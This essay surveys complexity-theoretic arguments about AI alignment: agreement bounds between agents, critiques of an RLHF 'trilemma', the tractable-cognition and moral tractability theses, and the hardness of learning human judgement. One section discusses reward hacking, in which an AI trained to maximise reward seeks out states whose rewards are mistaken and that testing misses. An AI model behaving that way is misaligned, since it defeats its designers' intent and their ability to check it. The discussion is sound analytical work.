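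For each task, the agents follow these steps:

1. They take turns sending their current expected score to a neighbour in a network.
2. An agent that receives a message rules out every state in which the sender would have sent a different one.
3. A program checks whether any single prior could have produced everyone's current beliefs. If none could, the agents go back to step 1.
4. Once such a prior exists, all of the agents adopt it and follow Aaronson's method until they agree.

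Whenever an agent learns something, it splits a group of states that it previously couldn't tell apart. Each agent can do this fewer than D times, so all N agents together can do it fewer than ND times. A surprising message may need about N steps to reach the agent who can learn from it, so building a common prior takes at most on the order of N²D messages per task. Over all M tasks, including the last step, the total is at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. The bound is the same if the agents send only "high", "medium" or "low" instead of exact numbers.

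With two agents and one task, this simplifies to about D + 1/(ε²δ²). For ε = δ = 0.1, the second term is 10,000. But if describing a state takes 50 bits, D is about 10^15, and at a thousand messages a second the conversation could last 36,000 years. The agents would spend nearly all of that time building a common prior, which Aaronson's agents have from the start.

Step 3 may not always end. Suppose neither the reviewer nor the AI has any private evidence, and they start with different probabilities, 50 and 90 per cent, that the change is safe. Each would report the same probability in every state, so hearing it rules out no states, and no single prior fits both probabilities. Nayebi's argument that the agents keep learning until they have a common prior therefore seems to need the extra assumption that they have enough evidence to share. Some disagreements about values may well be like this.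 The gap affects the upper bound, but not the bounds on the minimum communication needed for agreement.

### How much communication agreement requires

The upper bound is unchanged from the version Nayebi posted in February 2025. The published version adds lower bounds that depend on ν and D. In each row of the table, "necessary" means that some choice of objectives and priors requires that much communication.

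| | Order of growth | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages | Nayebi's protocol |
| Necessary | MN² log(1/ε) bits | any protocol |
| Necessary | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) bits | protocols that don't drive the agents' beliefs further apart |
| Necessary | MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits | protocols that first build a common prior, with each bit changing beliefs only slightly |

In the 2025 proof of the bound for any protocol, each agent has a private number and the objective depends on the sum of the numbers. With two agents, each has to learn the other's number approximately. Each bit can at best halve the range of numbers the listener still has to consider, so learning a number to within a thousandth of its range takes about ten bits. Computing power can't replace the missing information. Each of the M tasks uses fresh numbers, so what the agents learn on one task doesn't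 help with another, and the number of bits they must exchange grows in proportion to M.

Nayebi then multiplies by the number of pairs of agents, about N²/2, because every pair has to agree. This step doesn't follow for sums, because each agent could send a rounded number to a coordinator, who would add them up and send everyone the total. That takes 2N messages of about log₂(N/ε) bits each. With 1,000 agents and ε = 0.1, the total is about 28,000 bits, compared with 1.7 million if every pair had its own conversation. The construction therefore supports a bound that grows with N, but a bound that grows with N² would need a different construction.

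The required communication does grow with M, but only linearly. For one person and one AI with ε = 0.1, each value requires about three bits. A thousand unrelated values would take as much data as a short paragraph of text, and a million as much as a novel. The amount becomes prohibitive only if M is astronomically large, as in Nayebi's example of a separate objective for every state, which makes M as large as D.

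The bound in the last row comes closest to the upper bound, because it also grows with D, but it applies only to agents who insist on a common prior before they try to agree. If D is 10^15 and the prior distance is 0.01, building a common prior would take on the order of 10^13 bits. Yet before the agents see any evidence, their expected scores can differ by at most half the prior distance, or 0.005, which is already well within a tolerance of 0.1. Ziv Hellman, who introduced this measure of distance, proved in 2013 that two agents with nearly equal priors can't both knowingly expect to gain much by betting against each other. Close priors may therefore be enough for most purposes, although rare evidence can turn a small difference in priors into a large difference in conclusions.

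### Limited computing power and rare states

Nayebi also considers agents that can't calculate their expectations exactly. These agents can look up the score of a state and sample from one another's priors, and their messages contain small random errors. To interpret a message, an agent has to simulate what the sender would have said in various states. That includes simulating how the sender interpreted the previous message, and so on back to the first. Each message multiplies the number of samples by at least 400 if ε = 0.1, so a conversation of ten messages takes about 10^26 samples.

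In Nayebi's worked example, two agents with the same prior discuss a single task with ε = δ = 1/2, and the upper bound on the number of samples and look-ups has about 19 trillion digits. The bound is for one protocol, so it doesn't show that the agents need that many. Most of the bound comes from a further requirement that an observer should find it hard to tell their conversation from one between perfect reasoners. Agreement alone would be trivial at this tolerance, since an agent that always answers 0.5 is never more than 0.5 away from any other agent's answer.

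Nayebi also proves a lower bound for this kind of sampling protocol. If two priors differ only by ν in the probability of some very rare state, the agents must draw on the order of 1/ν samples before their first message. Nayebi lets ν shrink exponentially as the number of states D grows, so the number of samples grows like e^D, which is more than 10^43 for only 100 states.

From this result and the bound involving Dν, Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Nayebi argues that any feasible number of samples leaves some harmful states unexamined, so the reward for those states may be wrong. In a June 2026 talk with the same title as the paper, Nayebi made the stronger claim that every reward function can be hacked somewhere.

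A needle this rare hardly affects the agents' expected score. If a disaster has probability e^(−100) and scores 0 while every other state scores 1, ignoring it changes the expected score by less than 10^(−43). The disaster matters only if something makes it likely. Training an AI to maximise reward can make it likely, because training favours any behaviour that leads to high-reward states, including those where the reward is a mistake. Suppose designers run a million random tests on a task with 2^50 states, 1,000 of which have badly wrong rewards. The tests have about a one in a million chance of finding even one of those 1,000, but an AI that searches for high rewards might find one quickly.

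But the theorem doesn't show that the rewards for unexamined states are wrong, or that an AI will find the errors. A reward model doesn't learn about each state separately, and it may score new states correctly because they resemble ones it has seen. So the theorem explains how reward hacking can survive extensive testing, but calling it "inevitable" is too strong. Nayebi's practical advice is to concentrate tests on the states where a mistake would do the most harm, rather than try to cover all states evenly, and this advice doesn't depend on reward hacking being inevitable.

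### Whether human values are as unrelated as the proof requires

Nayebi treats the difficulty of reaching agreement in this model as a warning about practice, because real agents are less rational than the model's and their messages are noisier. But the theorem concerns worst-case objectives, so extending it to "all human values" depends on whether real values resemble those objectives.

In the proof, each task has its own private numbers. If the number for one task were always seven more than the number for another, a single exchange would settle both tasks. M is therefore the number of unrelated values, but many human values are related. Someone who objects to lying probably also objects to misleading statistics, and an AI that knows this person's general attitude needs more information only about the exceptions.

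Nobody could have a separate, unrelated value for each of 10^15 states. An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so even a person who formed a new value every second would fall far short. People can judge situations they have never faced, but they do so by applying attitudes they already have, so those judgements are related to one another.

The total is still manageable when everyone in the world is included. If each of 8 billion people had 1,000 unrelated values, recording them all at about three bits per value would take roughly 3 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Collecting the answers would be an enormous project, but not intractable in the sense of complexity theory. An AI that had the answers would then need a rule for combining them, such as a voting rule, but it wouldn't have to persuade everyone to agree.

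Much of this information may already be in the vast amount of text that language models learn to predict during pretraining. When Nayebi summarised the results on an online forum, one reader suggested that human values might be large, complex and fragile, yet almost entirely deducible from that text. Developers would then only have to point the model to the right part of what it had learned.

Nayebi replied that pretraining doesn't evade the lower bound, because a pointer is a compressed index into a large set of possibilities, and someone has to supply the information that distinguishes them at some stage. The reader agreed but answered that 30 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read) amount to about 10^15 bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to supply than others.

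Nayebi is right about the number of bits, but the reader is also right that conveying them takes little extra communication, because people wrote most of the pretraining text for other reasons. A pointer to one of a billion candidate sets of values also needs only 30 bits. However, the text is repetitive and represents some groups much better than others, and a model that can predict people's judgements won't necessarily act on them. Pretraining therefore weakens the case that alignment needs too much communication, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to supply the right pointer.

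Developers can make D smaller by grouping states together when the objective doesn't depend on the difference between them. Suppose a medical decision depends on only 10 of 50 yes-or-no facts about a patient. Once someone has found out which 10 matter, D falls from about 10^15 to 1,024, and building a common prior is no longer the largest part of the work.

In the talk, Nayebi recommended reducing both quantities. A coding assistant needs only a few objectives that suit its work, and a more general system could start from a small set of widely accepted ones, such as corrigibility, the disposition to accept human correction (see the section on targets for limited agents). The advice is sensible even if the full range of human values is more compressible than Nayebi's worst case assumes.

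### The claimed trilemma for RLHF

*Position* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that no RLHF system can represent diverse human values, resist disturbances and remain tractable all at once. It calls this the alignment trilemma, and claims to prove that representing a global population robustly takes exponentially many operations. Its definitions don't support such a strong conclusion.

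Sahoo and colleagues define a system as ε-representative if the average value that people place on its behaviour is within ε of the value estimated from the reward model. This condition concerns the accuracy of the estimate, so a system that everyone hates would satisfy it if the reward model predicted the hatred. It also concerns only the average, so a system that delights 90 per cent of people and appals the rest can count as representative. Estimating such an average to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 randomly chosen people, as in the opinion poll, however large the population is. Sahoo and colleagues say that true global representation needs 10 million to 100 million samples.

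They call a system δ-robust if, when a disturbance such as a misleading input or corrupted training data occurs, the average value of its behaviour stays above some minimum with probability at least 1 − δ. They draw the disturbance at random in this definition, although they describe δ-robustness as protection against the worst case. For δ = 0.001, about 3,000 random tests without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that a system meets the standard.

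Their definition of tractability is the usual one, with a polynomial limit on both samples and computing steps. It is easy to find a system that has all three properties under these definitions. Suppose a model gives the same polite refusal to every request, everyone values this at 0.3, and the minimum acceptable value is also 0.3. The reward model can easily learn this value, and no disturbance changes the model's behaviour. A real impossibility theorem would need a higher minimum and an assumption about how much people's values vary.

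Sahoo and colleagues say that the number of operations is at least on the order of κ × 2^d/(ε²nδ), where d is the number of features that describe a context. They state this bound without deriving it, and later call their arguments "complexity sketches". They use n for the size of the population, so the bound falls as the population grows, which is the opposite of what they argue. They also say that the computation required becomes a barrier beyond about a million people and 50 features. At that size, with ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001 and κ = 1, the formula gives about 10^16 operations, which a modern AI chip can perform in around ten seconds.

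Their claim that finding the most damaging disturbance is NP-hard is stronger, since a sufficiently general set of disturbances could encode a 3-SAT formula. But NP-hardness alone doesn't imply that the search takes 2^d steps, even if P ≠ NP. They get another figure by multiplying the number of possible disturbances by the number of people, which treats developers as having to ask every person about every disturbance instead of taking a random sample.

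The practical concern behind the trilemma is still reasonable. Developers often collect feedback from small groups of fairly similar annotators, and a single reward can hide disagreement among users, as the distortion results also showed. Sahoo and colleagues suggest settling for about 30 core values, or testing against 100 realistic scenarios instead of every possible context. They also roughly estimate how unrepresentative and fragile current systems are, but acknowledge that they have no measurements of either.

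A stricter definition of representativeness would require accurate estimates for every group of people, not only for the population as a whole. With 1,000 cultural groups and 10,000 people sampled from each, developers would need 10 million responses, which is within the range Sahoo and colleagues give. The number of responses grows in proportion to the number of groups, so it is polynomial. It would grow exponentially with the number of personal traits if every combination of traits counted as a separate group, since 33 yes-or-no traits already give more combinations than there are people. Most of those groups would have one member or none, and a model could learn their preferences only by generalising from similar people.

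## Whether human minds show that morality is tractable

People regularly make moral judgements within seconds, and their brains are physical objects with limits like any computer's. One reply to the hardness results is therefore that people couldn't judge right and wrong if doing so were intractable, so any theory that implies it is intractable must misdescribe what they do. Cognitive scientists have made the same kind of argument about mental capacities in general.

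### The tractable-cognition thesis

The tractable-cognition thesis is that minds compute only tractable functions. A function here is a rule that assigns an output to every input, such as a verdict to every body of evidence. The argument that van Rooij (2003) sets out for the thesis in *Tractable Cognition* assumes that mental processes follow some algorithm and that they are physical processes that take up time and space. If the thesis is true, any theory that implies people compute an intractable function is wrong or incomplete.

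David Marr, who studied vision, proposed in 1982 that psychologists should describe a mental capacity at three levels. The computational level gives the function, the algorithmic level gives the procedure, and the implementation level gives the hardware. For addition, the function is the sum of two numbers, the procedure might be carrying digits or counting on fingers, and the hardware might be a brain or a pocket calculator. The thesis concerns the computational level, because if the function itself is intractable, no procedure can compute it fast.

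In the most common version of the thesis, "tractable" means solvable in polynomial time. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater used it to reject logic-based theories of everyday reasoning, because checking whether a set of beliefs is consistent is NP-hard.

Van Rooij (2008) argues in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* that this version is too strict and may lead psychologists to reject true theories. A problem can be NP-hard because of one part of the input that stays small in real life. She therefore requires only that a cognitive function be fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice.

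Without the words "small in practice", the thesis would exclude almost nothing, because every solvable problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is the size of the whole input. Researchers have to determine whether a parameter is small in practice by observation rather than mathematics.

### A model of belief analysed both ways

The philosopher Paul Thagard models deciding what to believe as a search for the most coherent set of claims. Two claims are linked if they support each other or conflict. A person satisfies a supporting link by accepting both claims or rejecting both, and a conflicting link by accepting one and rejecting the other. The task is to satisfy as many links as possible.

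Thagard has applied the model to juries. Suppose a neighbour places the accused at the scene, and the accused's brother places him at home. Each witness's honesty supports that witness's story, but the two stories conflict. The witnesses agree on everything else, so the honesty of each supports the honesty of the other. A juror can satisfy any three of these four links but not all four, because satisfying the three supporting links means accepting or rejecting both stories together.

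A juror could try all 16 combinations for four claims, but 50 claims have about 10^15, and no fast method works in general. If every link is a conflict, the task is to divide the claims into two groups with as many conflicts as possible between them, which is the NP-hard problem maximum cut. The polynomial version of the thesis therefore implies that Thagard's theory is false.

Thagard's theory is more plausible under the fixed-parameter version. Van Rooij proved that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of conflicts. One method is to try every way of accepting or rejecting the claims that take part in a conflict. For each combination, only supporting links remain, and a program can settle the other claims in polynomial time. If a trial involves 200 claims but only five conflicts, at most ten claims take part in a conflict, which leaves at most 2^10 = 1,024 easy problems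 to solve. With 50 conflicts, there could be 2^100. Thagard's theory is therefore plausible for trials with few direct conflicts, and researchers could count the conflicts in real trials.

### Objections to the thesis

If the inputs that make a problem hard never come up, van Rooij argues, then the theory covers the wrong set of inputs. For example, if no trial has thousands of conflicting claims, a theory of jurors should leave such trials out, and theorists can analyse the restricted problem. The argument is sound, but someone still has to find the restriction, and it is rarely obvious from everyday life.

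Many psychologists keep an NP-hard theory and add that the mind uses a heuristic, a fast procedure that usually gives the right answer. *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2010) argues that this doesn't work because the heuristic computes a different function. Wherever the two functions differ, the theory predicts one response and the heuristic another, so evidence for either is evidence against the other. A psychologist who believes in the heuristic should change the theory to match it.

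They also prove that there must be infinitely many exceptions if P ≠ NP. If there were finitely many, a programmer could store the right answers in a table, and the table and the heuristic together would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. This matters less for psychology than it might seem, because a finite table could have more entries than there are atoms in a brain, and a heuristic with infinitely many exceptions could still be right about every case that anyone will ever meet.

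It is also unclear where good heuristics would come from. Some theorists suggest that evolution supplied them, but Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that this only moves the intractability from the mind to evolution. Evolution may, however, have produced only mediocre heuristics.

Another common suggestion is that minds find approximate answers. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that for many NP-hard problems, including Thagard's, no fast procedure can always come within a fixed distance of the right answer. Suppose a fast program always returned a set of beliefs that differed from the most coherent set on at most three claims out of 100. There are only 166,751 ways to change up to three claims, so a second program could try them all and keep the best, which would solve the original problem.

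The theorem concerns which claims a person accepts, not the number of links satisfied. Accepting or rejecting each claim by coin toss satisfies half of the links on average, and better methods exist. But satisfying nearly all of the links is not always enough, because a juror who does so may still convict the wrong person.

A more basic objection is that brains and their inputs are finite, whereas complexity theory describes what happens as inputs grow without limit. Van Rooij agrees that growth rates don't matter when the whole input is small, but thinks the input to many mental tasks isn't small. Szymanik and Verbrugge (2018), in *Tractability and the computational mind*, add that nobody can say what the limit on input size is. They compare unlimited inputs to the point masses of Newtonian physics, which don't exist but simplify the theory and still fit the evidence.

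The critic is right that the growth rate of processing time isn't all that matters. *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* (2025) distinguishes how quickly processing time grows from whether processing finishes soon enough for the task. A polynomial-time procedure can be too slow for a driver who has half a second to brake. But exponential growth matters even for problems of ordinary size. Even if each of the brain's 86 billion neurons could check possibilities on its own, an exhaustive search could handle only about 36 more yes-or-no items than a single neuron could in the same time.

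### What the experiments show

Psychologists can test whether the features that make a problem hard for computers also make it hard for people. They could do this with analogies. In Dedre Gentner's theory, people understand an analogy by matching the relations in one domain to those in another, as when a student matches the sun to an atom's nucleus and the planets to its electrons. Finding the best match is NP-hard in general. *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, by van Rooij, Evans and colleagues, uses this theory to illustrate how to find which parts of the input make a problem hard.

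Their analysis is mathematical, but the approach yields predictions. Four objects on each side can be paired up in only 24 ways, while ten can be paired up in about 3.6 million. If the number of objects makes analogies hard, people should do worse as experimenters add objects, but not much worse when a story about the same few objects gets longer.

Szymanik and Verbrugge review several existing experiments. In 1961 Roger Shepard and colleagues taught volunteers six artificial categories. The objects had three yes-or-no features, and each category contained four of the eight possible objects. Jacob Feldman showed in 2000 that the categories people found harder to learn tended to need longer logical formulas to define them. The formula for the easiest category mentions one feature once, while the formula for the hardest mentions features ten times. Across 76 further categories with three or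 four features, formula length explained half of the variation in difficulty.

This is good evidence that people find complicated descriptions hard, but it is little evidence about running time, since with four features a learner could list all 16 possible objects. In a later analysis by Steven Piantadosi and colleagues, a logical language in which reasoning is tractable fitted people's answers less well than languages in which it is intractable, which counts somewhat against the thesis.

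Ordinary sentences can also be hard to check. To check "most of the guests are tired", a listener only has to count. "Most of the guests know each other" is much harder to check if it means that more than half of the guests form a group in which everyone knows everyone else, because the listener then has to look for a large clique, which is an NP-complete problem. Szymanik and Verbrugge report that the computing resources needed to check a sentence have predicted how difficult people find it, including on either side of the border between tractable and intractable sentences.

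Reasoning about other people's minds fits the theory less well. In a false-belief task, a child hears a story in which someone moves a chocolate bar without another character's knowledge, and then has to say where that character thinks it is. Children can usually do this at about four, and between five and seven they begin to answer questions about what one character believes about another's belief. Iris van de Pol and colleagues proved in 2015 that tracking beliefs through a series of events is PSPACE-complete. The problem becomes fixed-parameter tractable if there are few changes and each involves few possible events, as in the stories experimenters use. But it is intractable in general even without beliefs about beliefs, so this analysis doesn't explain why children take years longer to master them. Memory may be the reason, since children who do well on complex memory tasks also do better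 on questions about beliefs about beliefs.

Turn-taking games show the opposite mismatch. In one example, player 1 can stop the game and get 3 points, or pass. Player 2 can then stop, which gives 4 points to player 1 and 3 to himself, or pass. If both pass, player 1 chooses either 2 points for himself and 1 for player 2, or 1 for himself and 4 for player 2. He would take the 2 points, so player 2 will stop earlier to get 3 points instead of 1. Player 1 should therefore pass at the start, because he will get 4 points instead of 3. A program can solve any such game in polynomial time by working backwards like this. Yet children don't learn to do this until a few years after they master beliefs about beliefs, and adults often play badly until someone trains them step by step.

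The difficulty sometimes lies in how a researcher has modeled a task, so an intractable model doesn't prove that the task itself is intractable. In the muddy children puzzle, each of n children can see every forehead but their own, and they have to work out from one another's silence whether they are muddy. The usual model lists every combination of clean and muddy children, which is about a million for 20 children. Nina Gierasimczuk and Jakub Szymanik found a representation that needs only 2n + 1 elements, or 41 for 20 children.

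These experiments could not easily refute the tractable-cognition thesis. They mostly use small inputs, and if people fail on larger ones, a defender can say the mind computes a more restricted function. The main support for the thesis is still that brains are physical.

### The moral tractability thesis

Stenseke applies the same reasoning to ethics. According to the moral tractability thesis, people's moral behaviour, problem-solving and thought are limited to computation that is tractable in van Rooij's fixed-parameter sense. Stenseke suggests four uses for the thesis.

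Tractability can be a standard for judging moral theories and a guide to blame. Philosophers should revise a theory meant to guide action if it demands more than its followers can compute. A nurse who ignores the only patient on a ward has no excuse, but a nurse who has to schedule 40 patients whose treatments interfere with one another may fail because they run out of time, even if they care about the patients.

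Psychologists could also use the thesis to rule out models of moral thought that would take too long and to look for the shortcuts people use. Finally, Stenseke hopes that the thesis can connect the ideal with the feasible. The rules that would do the most good, among those an agent with certain resources could follow, would define "the best this agent could do" (see the section on targets for limited agents).

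The research method is the easiest of these to defend, because it needs only the claim about human minds. Using the thesis as a standard for theories also requires the principle that "ought" implies "can". Using it as a guide to blame requires care, because hardness theorems show little about any single case. A best feasible rule may exist, but finding it could itself be intractable. Rich and colleagues make a similar argument about evolution and good heuristics.

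Stenseke also warns that any conclusions about human morality are speculative, because people rely on emotions, guilt and relationships that the formal problems leave out. This weakens the reply to the hardness results. People's success in making moral judgements shows that whatever they compute is tractable, but they may be solving a different and easier problem than finding the best plan under utilitarianism.

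### Actual judgements as an alignment target

The reply is more useful for alignment if the target is human judgement itself. A brain reaches a moral judgement in a limited number of physical steps. If a computer can simulate those steps without a huge slowdown, some program can reach the same judgement in a reasonable time, so a target defined by the judgements people actually make can't be too hard to compute.

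For example, finding the best combination of drugs is NP-hard when many drugs interact. Finding what a particular doctor would prescribe after an hour's thought is not NP-hard, because an hour of that doctor's thinking is enough to find it. But a system with this target would copy the doctor's mistakes. If the doctor missed the best combination by adding one drug at a time, a perfectly aligned copy would miss it too.

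The argument assumes that computers can efficiently imitate everything brains do, which some philosophers deny. It also applies only to situations that a person can take in. A judge given a million-page contract would read only part of it, and the alignment target would be whatever the judge concluded from that part. Combining many people's judgements can be intractable even if each judgement is easy, as with Kemeny's rule when there are many options.

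Many people would prefer an AI to follow what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, rather than their actual judgements, which can depend on mood, ignorance or the order of the questions. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a target of this kind for humanity as a whole, called coherent extrapolated volition. Nobody has ever made such an idealised judgement, so the speed at which people make ordinary judgements is no evidence that idealised ones are tractable.

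The time needed to compute an idealised target grows in proportion to the amount of reflection it allows. Simulating a year of one person's thought would take a year at the brain's own speed, or about nine hours on a machine a thousand times faster. A target that specifies a year of reflection is therefore no harder in principle than one that specifies an hour.

A person with unlimited time to reflect and enough paper could carry out any algorithm by hand, including an exhaustive search through every possible plan. Predicting the person's final opinion would then include solving NP-hard and PSPACE-hard problems. The person might never reach a final opinion, and whether they would is undecidable in general, for the same reason that no program can tell whether every other program will stop. A developer can avoid this by setting a time limit, but a longer limit might have led to a different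 opinion.

Even for actual judgements, the argument shows only that a suitable program exists. Nobody knows how to extract a person's moral function from their brain, so a developer would have to infer it from examples of the person's judgements. This may be hard even when the function is easy to compute (see the section on learning human judgement from examples).

### Whether ideals should fit minds

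Stenseke's proposal to revise theories that demand too much has a precedent in work on rationality. Christopher Cherniak argued in 1986 that nobody could meet one traditional ideal, which is to draw every appropriate conclusion that follows from one's beliefs. He proposed that a rational person need draw only some of those conclusions. Oaksford and Chater compared expecting people to be rational on intractable tasks to expecting them to breathe underwater. Developers have a practical reason to favor such revisions, because if they can't compute what an ideal requires, they often can't tell how far a system falls short of it.

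Van Rooij makes an exception for theories of how people ought to think, which she says need to be sound but not necessarily tractable. But she doubts it makes sense to judge people against a standard no physical system could meet.

The opposing view is that adjusting moral ideals to what human minds can manage confuses what is right with what is easy. A rule to ignore the effects of one's actions on strangers would make moral problems much simpler, but nobody would count this in its favour. Tractability may help people choose between theories that are plausible on other grounds, but it can't make a theory plausible.

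An ideal that fits one mind may also be wrong for another. If there are 25 drugs, a doctor can't compare all 33 million combinations, but a computer can do so in about a second. Judging both by what the doctor can do would excuse the computer for missing the best prescription when it could easily have found it, while judging both by what the computer can do would condemn the doctor for failing to do the impossible. It seems better to judge both prescriptions by the same ideal, and to consider each agent's limits only when deciding whether to blame it. On this view, the moral tractability thesis can guide blame without being a standard for moral theories.

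## Learning human judgement from examples

Developers train models on examples of human judgement so that the models will judge as people do. This seems to avoid the earlier difficulties, because the lengthy computation happens only once. Training can take months on thousands of chips, but the finished model can then answer each question in seconds.

Training doesn't help if the target is intractable. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no program of polynomial size and speed can solve an NP-hard problem on every input, however much computation went into building it. But if the target is people's actual judgements, a fast program presumably exists. The difficulty is finding it, which takes examples and computing time.

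### How many examples are enough

In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which became the standard definition of learning from examples. The learner starts with a set H of hypotheses, or candidate rules for labelling cases, one of which labels every case correctly. It receives random cases from some source, each with its correct label. It must then, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a hypothesis that mislabels at most a fraction ε of new cases from the same source. This must hold for every possible source, and an efficient learner does it in polynomial time.

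With unlimited computing time, the learner could discard every hypothesis that gets an example wrong and return any that remains. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases gets all m examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). With |H| hypotheses in total, the probability that any such hypothesis remains is less than |H| × e^(−εm). This is at most δ if m is at least (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ).

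Suppose a judge condemns an act whenever it has an odd number of the features on some private list. No real person judges like this, but such "parity rules" help show what makes learning hard. With 100 possible features, there are 2^100 possible lists. For ε = δ = 0.01, the bound is 100 × (69.3 + 4.6), or about 7,400 examples. Doubling the number of possible lists would add only 69 examples.

Real judges sometimes contradict themselves, so there may be no hypothesis that fits every example. The learner must then estimate how often each hypothesis is wrong. Estimating this to within one percentage point for all 2^100 hypotheses at once takes about 373,000 examples, which is still feasible. However, the guarantee covers only new cases from the same source. A model that is wrong about 1 per cent of everyday dilemmas could be wrong about every dilemma of some rare kind.

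For large neural networks, the bound is too pessimistic to be useful. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so the bound is about 1.1 trillion examples. Networks can often learn from far fewer because of their inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some hypotheses over others that fit the examples equally well.

### Why a small sample can still need a huge computation

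The bound does not include the time it takes to find a surviving hypothesis. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) makes the same point about a more general theorem from 1989, which gives the number of examples needed even when H is infinite. The obvious way to use that many examples is to try every hypothesis, which would take far too long with 2^100 private lists.

A program can learn a parity rule quickly if every label is correct. Each example gives an equation about which features are on the list, and the program can solve thousands of such equations in under a second by eliminating one unknown at a time. This method fails if a tenth of the labels are wrong, and some cryptographers rely on the assumption that no fast method works with that many errors.

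Other rules are hard to find even when every label is right. Suppose a judge has three lists of conditions and permits an act if it meets every condition on at least one list. Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved in 1988 that finding three lists that fit a set of examples is NP-hard, by translating map colouring into this problem. Each country becomes a condition. For each country, there is a permissible act that meets every condition except that country's. For each border, there is an impermissible act that meets every condition except those of the two neighbours.

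If three lists fit these examples, we can give each list a different colour and give each country the colour of a list that permits its act. Neighbours then get different colours, because a list that permitted both of their acts would contain neither country's condition, so it would also permit the act that lacks both, which the examples forbid. Conversely, any valid colouring gives three lists that fit the examples. The list for each colour contains the conditions of all countries that don't have that colour.

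This hardness disappears if the learner can state its answer in a different form. The three-list rule is equivalent to a set of requirements of the form "the act meets at least one of these three conditions", one for each way of picking one condition from each list. With 20 conditions there are only 1,350 possible requirements of up to three conditions. A program can start with all of them and delete each one that some permissible act violates. This form allows more hypotheses, which raises the bound for ε = δ = 0.01 from about 4,600 examples to 94,000, so the developer saves computation by collecting more data.

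Michael Kearns and Valiant showed in 1994 that, if public-key codes are secure, some functions that are easy to compute remain hard to learn whatever form the answer takes. In a public-key code, anyone can encode a message but only the owner of a secret key can decode it. Anyone can therefore produce unlimited examples by encoding random bits. A program that learned from these examples to predict the hidden bit in new messages, even slightly better than by guessing, would have broken the code. The owner of the key, however, can compute every answer quickly.

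### The claim that human behaviour is intractable to learn

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much broader claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They argue that no method can feasibly learn human-like behaviour from data, even if it only has to do slightly better than chance. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

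In the formal problem, a situation s is a string of n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. The engineer can draw random examples of situations and human responses, and must find a program of at most K bits whose behaviour is human-like with probability at least |B_s|/|B| + ε(n). The first term is the probability that a random behaviour would be human-like. The second can be very small, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. For example, if 10 of 1,000 behaviours are human-like and n is 1,000, a program that is human-like 1.1 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent by chance, could be enough. The engineer's method is also allowed to fail on most attempts.

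The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a size limit k and examples from some source, each labelled yes or no. Either some fast program of at most k bits always predicts the label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, if the translation of NP problems into this one may use random numbers.

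Now suppose a fast method existed for Dr Ingenia's task. It would solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the method examples from the source, with K = k, and let it produce a program.
2. Test this program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best score.
4. Answer "perfect" if the best score is noticeably above chance, and "chance" otherwise.

If a perfect program exists, at least one attempt will almost certainly beat chance. If none exists, nothing the method produces can pass the test. The method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time with a small probability of error, which theorists believe is impossible.

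Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human only until someone tests it rigorously. They apply this to separate capacities such as language and reasoning as well as to whole minds, so it would presumably cover moral judgement too. One of their reasons is that if engineers could quickly model each capacity and combine the models, they could quickly model the whole mind, which van Rooij and colleagues argue is infeasible. But this implies only that at least one capacity is hard to model or that the models are hard to combine, so moral judgement could still be one of the easy capacities.

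### The objection that human behaviour has structure

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that Dr Ingenia's examples come from human behaviour, while the proof allows examples from any source that a fast program could imitate. A method that learned human behaviour might fail on these other sources, in which case it wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

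The same proof would show that nobody can train a program to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection on which neural networks succeeded in 2012. It would even rule out training a program to tell bright images from dark ones. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular logical formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete in general.

This objection is correct. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn from every source, as Kearns and Valiant's work already implied. Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave the engineer perfect data and a very low standard. But they also made the task harder by requiring the method to work on sources unrelated to people.

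Van Rooij stresses that the sources aren't completely arbitrary, because a fast process must be able to generate the examples. Guerzhoy replies that this still allows far too much. For example, it allows behaviour that depends on a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it.

A better defence might be that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, including encryption, so some human behaviour must be unlearnable. But people who do this write down intermediate steps, which could make learning easier if the data include them. If the data leave out the steps and the secret key, failure to predict the result is unsurprising, and we can infer little from it about human minds. We can infer even less about morality, because people can often work out one another's moral standards, which they couldn't do if those standards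 worked like a secret code.

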